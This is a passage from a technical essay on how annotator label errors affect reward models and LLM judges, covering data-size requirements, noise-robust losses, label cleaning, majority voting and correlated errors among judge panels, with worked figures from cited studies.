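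Revising the criteria without checking the judge's verdicts against the labels would avoid some of this risk, but it can lower accuracy. When Xie and colleagues dropped the check with Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 85.8% on RM-Bench and barely changed on RewardBench 2, from 82.3% to 82.0%. To measure the effect of label errors directly, one could flip a known share of the 70 labels, run both versions and see which loses more accuracy.

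### What more pairs buy a reward model

For reward models, researchers often report the gain from doubling the number of training pairs. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.1% per doubling for the 2020 dataset of Reddit summaries, up to 65,000 pairs. In their own tests, the largest gains were 2.4% to 4.7%, on SafeRLHF. Larger base models gained less from each doubling, presumably because they started with more knowledge.

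A reward model trained on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF reached 95% of the accuracy it got from the whole dataset, but with SafeRLHF it needed at least half the pairs. As with label flips, the model kept less than 95% of the lift. On RewardBench, adding pairs often didn't help and sometimes hurt, and Shen and colleagues report that training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They conclude that a dataset's content may matter more than its size. These are 2024 results with fairly weak base models, and other developers they cite still saw gains at 2.9 million pairs.

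Far fewer examples can be enough if the base model already provides most of what the scorer needs. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained two kinds of scorer on 500 pairs. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The other was a classifier trained together with a small add-on to the weights. The table compares them with zero-shot judges on three preference datasets.

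| Scorer | Labelled pairs | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, zero-shot judge | 0 | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, linear probe | 500 | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained classifier | 500 | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, zero-shot judge | 0 | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

As a zero-shot judge, the smallest model did no better than chance, but 500 labels were enough to make it a useful scorer. With no labels, a developer who could run the 14-billion-parameter judge would have done better on Nectar and UltraFeedback, but not on HH-RLHF. Galatolo and Beloucif then trained chatbots on pairs that the probe had labelled. The chatbots improved as the probe's training set grew to 500 pairs, but only slightly more when it grew to 1,000.

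In a more current comparison, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on 20,160 pairs of websites. The model matched users' votes on 70.2% or 70.8% of 6,858 test pairs (the paper gives both figures). The best off-the-shelf judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched 69.1% with no training pairs. About 20,000 labels therefore put a fairly small model one or two points ahead of a commercial one. The base models differ and the comparison includes only one training size, so we can't tell whether 5,000 labels would have been enough to match Gemini.

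### How label errors change the requirement

In theory, if a fraction e of labels flip at random, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)². The table applies this factor to three training sets and one prompt. The headings give the sizes that would be enough if every label were correct.

| Error rate (e) | Factor | Prompt of 8 | 500 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 20,000 pairs | Doublings lost |
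|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 13 | 780 | 15,600 | 31,000 | 0.6 |
| 16% | 2.2 | 17 | 1,080 | 21,600 | 43,000 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 32 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 2.0 |
| 37% | 14.8 | 118 | 7,400 | 148,000 | 296,000 | 3.9 |

The last column helps a developer who can't collect more labels. At e = 25%, the errors lose as much information as halving the dataset twice. If accuracy rises 1.1% per doubling, that loss would lower it by about 2%, but at SafeRLHF's rates it would lower it by 5% to 9%. At e = 37%, the range is about 4% to 18%. These estimates assume that the gain per doubling is the same at every dataset size, which is at best approximately true.

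The table is a rough guide for other reasons too. Nobody has measured a true clean-data requirement for human preferences, because the datasets behind these sizes already contain errors. If 10,000 pairs were enough at an error rate of e₀, the right factor for a new rate is

((1 − 2e₀) / (1 − 2e))²

For example, if the label error rate rises from 16% to 25%, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of 1.85, from 10,000 to 18,500 rather than 40,000. This rule would not hold if the model memorised labels or the annotators shared a bias.

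The prompt column is the least reliable. It is based on the assumption that a judge averages its examples, as the toy classifiers do, but the judges He and colleagues tested had nearly stopped improving by four examples. A judge that gains nothing from five examples is unlikely to need 32 noisy ones. I would not apply the factor to Auto-Rubric at all, since its selection step doesn't average over labels.

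### Measuring accuracy against noisy labels

Random errors in the test labels multiply a scorer's measured lift by 1 − 2e, the same rule that applied to Wu's reward models. In terms of accuracy, if a judge's true accuracy is q and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, the measured agreement is

a = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

| Error rate (e) | Perfect judge | True accuracy 90% | True accuracy 80% | A 10-point gap shrinks to |
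|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 8.0 points |
| 16% | 84% | 77% | 70% | 6.8 points |
| 25% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 5.0 points |
| 37% | 63% | 60% | 58% | 2.6 points |

When 25% of the test labels are wrong at random (e = 25%), a judge that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 70% of the time, and the measured accuracy gap between any two judges halves. Random errors make the better judge's lead harder to detect, but it still comes out ahead with enough test pairs.

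A judge that doesn't share the annotators' mistakes can score at most 1 − e. The agreement rate between two annotators is lower than this because both make mistakes, but people often treat it as the ceiling. Galatolo and Beloucif describe their probe's accuracy of about 60% on HH-RLHF as close to a human ceiling of 63%. Two annotators who each err 25% of the time would agree on 63% of pairs, but a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 75%. Wu's smaller reward model reached about 67% on this dataset. If the highest estimate of HH-RLHF's error rate, 37%, were right, a perfect judge would score only 63%, so either the error rate is lower or the reward model had learned some of the annotators' mistakes.

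Solving the equation for q gives the correction:

q = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

GPT-4 agreed with the experts on MT-Bench 85% of the time. If each expert was wrong about 11% of the time, GPT-4's true accuracy was about 95%, so it may have made only half as many mistakes as a single expert.

The correction needs a good estimate of e. Suppose a judge agrees with 70% of the labels in HH-RLHF, where the estimate of e that treats both sides alike ranges from 20% to 30%. The judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 83% to 100%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. A two-point margin of error in the measured agreement becomes four points at e = 25% and nearly eight at e = 37%.

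### Telling two judges apart

To compare two judges, it is best to run both on the same pairs. Only the pairs on which their verdicts differ affect the result. Let d be the share of such pairs and Δ the true difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test pairs is about

n = 7.85 × d / ((1 − 2e)² × Δ²)

Label errors don't affect d, because the judges give the same verdicts whatever the labels are. The errors only shrink the measured difference, so the same factor appears here as in training.

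| Error rate (e) | 5-point difference, verdicts differ on 15% of pairs | 2-point difference, verdicts differ on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 470 | 1,960 |
| 10% | 740 | 3,070 |
| 16% | 1,020 | 4,240 |
| 25% | 1,880 | 7,850 |
| 37% | 6,970 | 29,000 |

A test set of a few hundred human-labelled pairs can distinguish a good judge from a poor one, but not two good judges from each other. One correct label is as useful as four labels with a 25% error rate, so paying experts to label 500 test pairs may be cheaper than collecting 2,000 crowdworker labels.

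Real comparisons are often harder than the table suggests, because two good judges mostly disagree on close pairs, where annotators make the most mistakes. The estimated error rates for Reddit summaries are 11% on easy pairs and 23% on hard ones. An even mix averages 17%, which would shrink the measured difference between two judges to 66% of its true size. If the judges differ only on the hard pairs, the difference shrinks to 54%, and the test needs about one and a half times as many pairs as the average error rate implies.

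*Interaction-as-a-Judge* compares a reward model with Gemini 3 Flash on 6,858 pairs of websites. If the two gave different verdicts on a quarter of the pairs, the test could reliably detect a measured gap of about 1.7 points. The reported gap is either 1.1 or 1.7 points, depending on which figure for the reward model is right. Each label is a single user's vote, and if a quarter of those votes are wrong, the true gap is twice as large as the measured one.

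### When judges and annotators make the same mistakes

The correction fails if the judge tends to be wrong on the same pairs as the annotators. In the earlier example, a tenth of the pairs contain made-up links, and annotators mislabel 70% of those pairs and 10% of the rest. Suppose one judge is wrong on every pair with made-up links and right on 90% of the others, while a second judge is unaffected by the links and is right on 90% of all pairs.

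| | Falls for the links | Ignores the links |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 81% | 90% |
| Agreement with the labels | 81% | 77% |
| Accuracy after correcting for e = 16% | 95% | 90% |

The worse judge scores about four points higher on the test, and the correction widens the gap. A larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

A reward model is especially likely to benefit from this, because it usually learns from the same annotators who label the test pairs. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, the training and test votes came from users of the same site, and the reward model could have learned voting habits that have little to do with quality. Those habits may explain some of its lead over the off-the-shelf judge. Prompted judges trained with RLHF can share people's mistakes too.

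Pairs in which the better answer is already known avoid the problem. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 pad each one with a reworded copy of the list. The copy added no information, so they knew the original was better without asking annotators. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. If annotators also tend to prefer longer answers, a test against their labels could have counted this mistake as correct.

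## What reduces the damage, and can the two be combined?

A developer with noisy preference pairs can change the training loss, clean the labels or pay for better ones. Changing the loss costs almost nothing, but the two best-known corrections have helped little in recent tests.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Both corrections take the error rate e as an input. Label smoothing, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied to reward models, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse:

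smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(label) + e L(reversed label)

With e = 25%, this loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10 and rises beyond it, so a model cannot reduce the loss further by memorising a wrong label with a huge margin.

The debiased loss subtracts the second term instead. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed it for DPO, and Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, compare it with several alternatives:

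debiased loss = [(1 − e) L(label) − e L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the reward model scores A, the correct response in the morning-star pair, two points above B. The table shows each loss when the label is correct, when it is wrong, and on average if 25% of labels on such pairs are wrong.

| Loss | Label says A (correct) | Label says B (wrong) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.63 |
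| Smoothed | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.88 |
| Debiased | −0.87 | 3.13 | 0.13 |

The debiased loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss would if every label were correct. A model that minimises it should therefore learn the full margins, whereas label smoothing shrinks them further.

The correction works only if the developer knows the error rate e. Suppose the true rate is 25%. If the developer assumes 16%, training proceeds as if about 13% of labels were still wrong. If the developer assumes 37%, the formula subtracts too much, so the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows and nothing limits the scores. Both 25% and 37% are defensible estimates for HH-RLHF.

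The other weakness of the debiased loss is its higher variance. In the table, the loss is 2 points higher on a wrong label than on a correct one under the ordinary loss, and 4 points higher under the debiased loss. Debiasing multiplies this gap by 1/(1 − 2e), so it would be 7.7 points at e = 37% and 20 at e = 45%. The debiased loss restores the margins but not the lost information, so at e = 25% the model still needs about four times as many labels as it would if they were error-free.

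Memorisation makes this worse. Xu and colleagues show that debiasing adds e/(1 − 2e) to the strength of every update. At e = 40% it adds 2, while the strength of an ordinary update never exceeds 1. The addition does not shrink as the margin grows, so if each pair has only one label and the model can fit pairs individually, it will keep widening the margin on wrong labels too.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the debiased loss on the random errors it was designed for. They flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dataset and trained two chatbots with several versions of DPO. After plain DPO, GPT-4 chose the chatbots' answers over the dataset's preferred answers in 58.0% and 60.2% of cases. The rates were 57.4% and 59.9% after debiased DPO, and 63.1% and 64.7% after Hölder-DPO, the team's own method.

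Hölder-DPO scales down the influence of labels that the model finds improbable. In the paper's analysis, the method multiplies each label's influence by the model's probability for that label, raised to a power that the paper sets to 2. On the morning-star pair, the factor is 0.78 for a correct label and 0.014 for a wrong one. Under the ordinary loss, a wrong label does the most damage where the model already ranks the pair well, and Hölder-DPO reverses this pattern. It would also ignore a correct label on a pair that the model confidently misranks, so it relies on the model getting most pairs right early in training.

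Symmetric losses don't require the developer to know e. A loss is symmetric if L(label) + L(reversed label) is the same at every margin. One example is the probability that the model gives to the rejected response. If a share e of labels flip, the average of such a loss is

(1 − 2e) L(correct label) + a constant

so its lowest point stays in the same place. This holds even if e varies between pairs, as long as it is below 50% on every kind of pair. With the morning-star margin at 2, a correct and a wrong label would push equally hard, each with a strength of about 0.10. The price is that the margins no longer correspond to probabilities, although the ranking survives. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, report that their method, which uses such a loss, matches or beats existing robust methods when noise is high.

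### When the errors depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues build their estimate of each pair's flip probability, ε, into the loss. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), alternates between updating the chatbot and updating a small logistic regression that predicts ε. A pair with ε = 50% has no effect on training. Above 50%, the update reverses because the method treats the label as flipped.

Labels in UltraFeedback were flipped according to features of the pair, and Llama-3.1-8B was trained with each method. The table gives the accuracy of the preferences implied by each resulting chatbot's probabilities.

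| Method | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 65.7% |
| Debiased loss | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| FA-DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% |

The gain of 14 points at 40% flips is by far the largest for any of these losses, but the errors in this test were unusually easy to find. The simulation flipped every pair whose computed flip probability exceeded 80%, so the errors followed an exact rule and were more regular than human mistakes. The correction model used only length, which was one of the features in that rule. FA-DPO's accuracy did not fall between 20% and 40% flips, which suggests that it had largely recovered the rule.

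The gains are smaller without added flips. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate stayed at about 67%. Accuracy also depended on training order. On another dataset with 20% flips, it was 97% to 99% when the flip predictor trained first and 77% to 85% when it didn't.

### Removing, correcting and reweighting labels

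In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their margins for each pair, where the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. The average margin was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. GPT-4's preference matched the recorded label on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest margins, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. A reward model trained only on the lowest-margin pairs did worse than chance. Reversing the labels on the lowest fifth improved models trained on those pairs.

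Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO for the same purpose and estimated that about 25% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong. Removing the suspect pairs improved every training method they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned data even beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. The 25% matches the estimate from agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, but it could be too low. In a test on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the same settings produced an estimate of only 24%. In many of the pairs removed from HH-RLHF, both responses answered a harmful request, so some of those pairs may be hard to judge rather than mislabeled.

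Newer filters work during training. Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM compares each labelled response with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning and leaves out the examples that fit worst. It worked best when the share left out was close to the true error rate. With noisy labels on NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, it lowered the squared error of a reward model's scores from 0.083 to 0.063, while the best older method reached 0.066. These errors were measured on scores for single responses, so they don't directly show how much pairwise accuracy would improve.

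Reversing suspect labels has also worked on a much larger scale. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a cleaning process that rejected 14 million of 40 million preference pairs. When they reversed the labels on rejected pairs and added those pairs back, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter reward model on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

A developer can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, using a small trusted dataset to set the weights. They train a reward model, measure its loss on the trusted pairs, and calculate how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. They then adjust the weights and repeat. For a reward model trained on 155,577 votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena, weighting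 reduced the loss on science, maths and coding pairs from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little about these subjects. Part of the gain must therefore come from giving relevant pairs more weight rather than from discounting wrong labels.

Most of these filters treat a label as suspect if it contradicts the general pattern, so they fail when the errors themselves form the pattern. In the earlier example, annotators mislabel 70% of pairs with made-up links. A reward model trained on those labels learns to prefer the links, so the filter flags the 30% of labels that are correct. Removing them leaves almost all the remaining labels in that tenth of the data wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for errors that resemble a systematic preference. A trusted dataset helps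 only if it contains such pairs with correct labels.

### Remedies for a prompt

For a prompted judge with a fixed set of examples, a developer can easily balance the A and B verdicts by including each example pair twice, once in each order, and changing the verdict letter to match. Four pairs then give four As and four Bs, even if some of the labels are wrong. This protects against the bias from showing one letter more often than the other, but a wrong label still teaches the judge to prefer the wrong response.

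Calibration removes a judge's general lean towards one verdict. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance when both responses are blank. The developer subtracts that lean, 0.85 in log-odds, from every later verdict. If the judge then gives A a 60% chance on a real pair, the correction lowers it to 39% and the verdict changes to B. When Bodner applied this to a commercial classifier, accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Measuring the lean on a batch of real cases instead raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, those prompts contained no labelled examples, so they lacked the imbalance that calibration might correct. For a pairwise judge, it is simpler to run each comparison with the responses in both orders and average the probabilities.

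Using several prompts with different examples should be less risky than using one. In the Bayesian model of a judge that is new to the standard, eight random examples mislead the judge in 7% of prompts at e = 25%. If the developer draws five separate sets of eight and takes a majority vote among the verdicts, the wrong standard wins about 0.3% of the time. At e = 37%, the risk falls from 23% to about 8%. These figures come from a simple model, not an experiment, and they depend on errors being random. If annotators share a bias, every set is likely to contain it. Voting also requires 40 labelled examples and five runs of the judge per comparison.

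The most reliable remedy for a fixed prompt is to have someone check every example, but a large retrieval pool is harder to clean. Bodner's main classifier lost 7.0 points when 30% of the pool had plausible wrong labels. Checking a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 of those points, and checking the tenth that appeared most often in prompts recovered 1.0. That difference is too small to show that the second method is better. The gain was roughly proportional to the amount of checking.

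Automatically cleaning the example pool did not help. Bodner removed examples whose labels contradicted the verdict the classifier gave when prompted without examples, and accuracy was 80.0% with the cleaned pool and 80.2% with the original. One likely reason is that the filter also removes correctly labeled examples that the classifier gets wrong, which are the most useful ones to show it.

Changing where the examples appear isn't a dependable fix either. On the main classifier, moving them from the option descriptions to a separate block roughly halved the extra harm from wrong labels that agreed with each other, but it increased that harm on two of six other classifiers. Bodner suggests deliberately mislabeling 30% of the pool before deployment to test whether a prompt with examples still beats one without.

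### Paying for more votes

The same pair can go to several annotators, with the majority deciding the label. If each annotator errs independently 25% of the time, a vote of three is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

Five votes leave about 10% of labels wrong and nine leave about 5%. The table shows how many pairs 1,000 annotations would cover and how many correctly labelled pairs those pairs would be worth in training, estimated with the factor (1 − 2e)².

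| Votes per pair | Pairs | Labels wrong after the vote | Worth in correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 25% | 250 |
| 3 | 333 | 16% | 157 |
| 5 | 200 | 10% | 126 |
| 9 | 111 | 5% | 90 |

For training a reward model, labeling new pairs once each is better than relabeling old ones, provided that new pairs are cheap and the errors are random. Training averages out random errors as a vote would, and each new pair also adds new content. A prompt has room for only a few examples, so it makes sense to collect several votes on each one to make its label reliable.

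The 5% figure is optimistic because people make some of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that ten human annotators provide about as much information as four to six independent ones on tasks that involve reasoning about short texts. Voting doesn't help on pairs where people can only guess, and it makes labels less accurate where most people are wrong. If 70% of annotators fall for a made-up link, a majority of nine falls for it 90% of the time.

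Careful checking can fix label errors that a vote can't, so one person who looks things up can be more useful than nine who don't. Liu and colleagues retrained a reward model with an average score of 71.0 after people had checked additional pairs in different ways. When the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidance, search engines and other AI models, it rose by 3.2.

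### Two ways to spend 1,000 annotations

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 annotations at an error rate of e = 25%. The developer could label 1,000 pairs once each and train a reward model on them, which gives the model about as much information as 250 correct labels but leaves no annotations for testing. Alternatively, the developer could collect nine votes on each of eight examples for a prompted judge, which takes 72 annotations, and use the remaining 928 to test it.

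Taking nine votes on each example would raise the share of eight-example prompts with no label errors from 10% with single labels to 67%. About 6% would still contain two or more errors.

The 928 test labels give about as much information as 232 correct ones. They would measure the judge's true accuracy to within about six points, enough to tell whether it is any good. They probably wouldn't show whether the eight examples helped. If the judge changes its verdict on 15% of pairs when it gets the examples, the test can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, and gains from examples are often smaller than that.

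The prompted judge is the better choice when an available model can already apply the standard. A reward model trained on the equivalent of 250 correct pairs is unlikely to match it, and the developer would have no test data to check whether it did. Training is better when the prompted judge's accuracy is near chance, when more annotations will follow, or when the developer needs a small model that is cheap to run. Galatolo and Beloucif's results include both situations, on different datasets.

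It therefore makes sense to test the judge on 200 pairs before deciding how to spend the other 800 annotations. A judge that is right 80% of the time would agree with about 65% of the noisy labels, and that many pairs are enough to distinguish 65% from 50%.

### A judge that labels the training data

The two approaches can also be combined by having a prompted judge label the pairs that train a reward model. The judge can label far more pairs than people could, and the reward model is cheaper to run than the judge. Skywork-Reward-V2 is the largest openly documented example among the systems discussed here.

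Liu and colleagues begin with a set of pairs that people have checked carefully. They train a reward model on judge-labelled pairs and test it on the human-checked set. For each pair it gets wrong, the pipeline searches a large collection for similar pairs that still need checking. For each of these, it retrieves similar human-checked pairs and puts them in the judges' prompt as few-shot examples. Several language models then vote on the label, and the new pairs are added to the training data. This cycle runs eight times and covers about a million pairs. A second stage extends the process to tens of millions of pairs with no further human checks.

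In a test of the first cycle, judge labels without retrieved examples raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points. Adding human-checked examples raised it by another 0.9, while direct human checks raised it by 2.3 over the starting model. The examples therefore provided part of the benefit of human work at little cost. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not produce a better reward model, which would be surprising if the pairs' errors were random and their content useful.

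#### One wrong example in the pipeline

Suppose the morning-star pair is wrongly labeled B when it enters the human-checked set. Skywork's checkers had to use a search engine for factual questions, so they would probably catch this error, but the example shows what a missed error would do.

The reward model correctly prefers A, but the pipeline counts this as a mistake because the recorded label is wrong. The pipeline collects eight similar pairs for each mistake and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each verdict it counts as correct, where p is the model's probability for the recorded label. If the model gives A an 88% chance, a correct label would add one new pair, while the wrong label adds eight. This can happen again in each of the eight cycles for as long as the reward model prefers A, so the wrong label could add up to 64 pairs.

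The judges then label these pairs, quite possibly with the morning-star example in their prompt, because retrieval selects similar examples. Some of them may pick a short, confident falsehood over a longer correct explanation. If they do, one human error becomes several wrong labels, all on the same kind of pair and all favouring the same kind of answer. These errors are input-dependent, even if the original mistake was random.

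The other examples in the prompt and the judges' own knowledge limit the damage. If the wrong example changes the verdict on a fifth of these pairs, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones, and the reward model ranks the pairs correctly but by smaller margins. If it changes more than half, the reward model learns the wrong ranking for that kind of pair. Labelling more pairs doesn't average the error out, because the judges' prompt contains the same wrong example each time. In the second stage, the pipeline accepts a pair without consulting the judges if the reward model's ranking already matches its label, so similar mistakes can go unchecked once the reward model has learned the mistake.

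There is direct evidence that judge-labelled data can transmit a bias. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025; a different team from Skywork's) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on labels and explanations from either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The version trained on GPT-4's output agreed with people slightly more often on ordinary comparisons (70.0% against 69.5% on MT-Bench), but on pairs where GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer, its accuracy was 18.2%, against 26.9% for the version trained on GPT-3.5's. It had apparently learned GPT-4's preference for its own style. Training only on pairs that both teachers labelled the same way narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the explanations seem to carry some of the bias too.

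### Why nine judges don't give nine votes

One safeguard is to have several judges label each pair, as Skywork does, but this helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Kohli tested a panel of nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of them, while the best single judge scored 95.5%. If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but erred independently, the vote would have reached 99.5%.

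The judges fell short because they tended to be wrong on the same pairs. A standard formula from survey research converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.44, the result is 2.0. Adding more such judges could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.3.

Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem. In a test on whether one sentence follows from another, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different developers. When the judges reasoned in writing first, their errors became more correlated. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily left the RewardBench score at 92.7%. Kohli's judges had no few-shot examples. If all nine had the same wrong example in their prompts, as they could in a pipeline like Skywork's, their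 errors would probably be even more correlated.

Disagreement within the panel is a useful sign that its verdict may be wrong, even though the judges' votes are partly redundant. In the same sentence test, the panel was right on 91% of unanimous cases and 63% of the others, so a developer with a limited budget for human checks should spend most of it on cases where the judges split. Some checks should still go to unanimous cases, because the panel was wrong on 9% of them, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

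Human labels can also determine how much the judges' labels should count. Driss and colleagues trained one reward model on 45,000 human-labelled pairs and another on those pairs plus 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The added labels brought no improvement when all pairs were weighted equally, but the mixture gave the best result when the weights were learned from a trusted set. The trusted set can be fairly small. In a separate test that varied the amount of trusted data, it worked best to keep 250 trusted pairs for setting the weights and add the rest to the training data.
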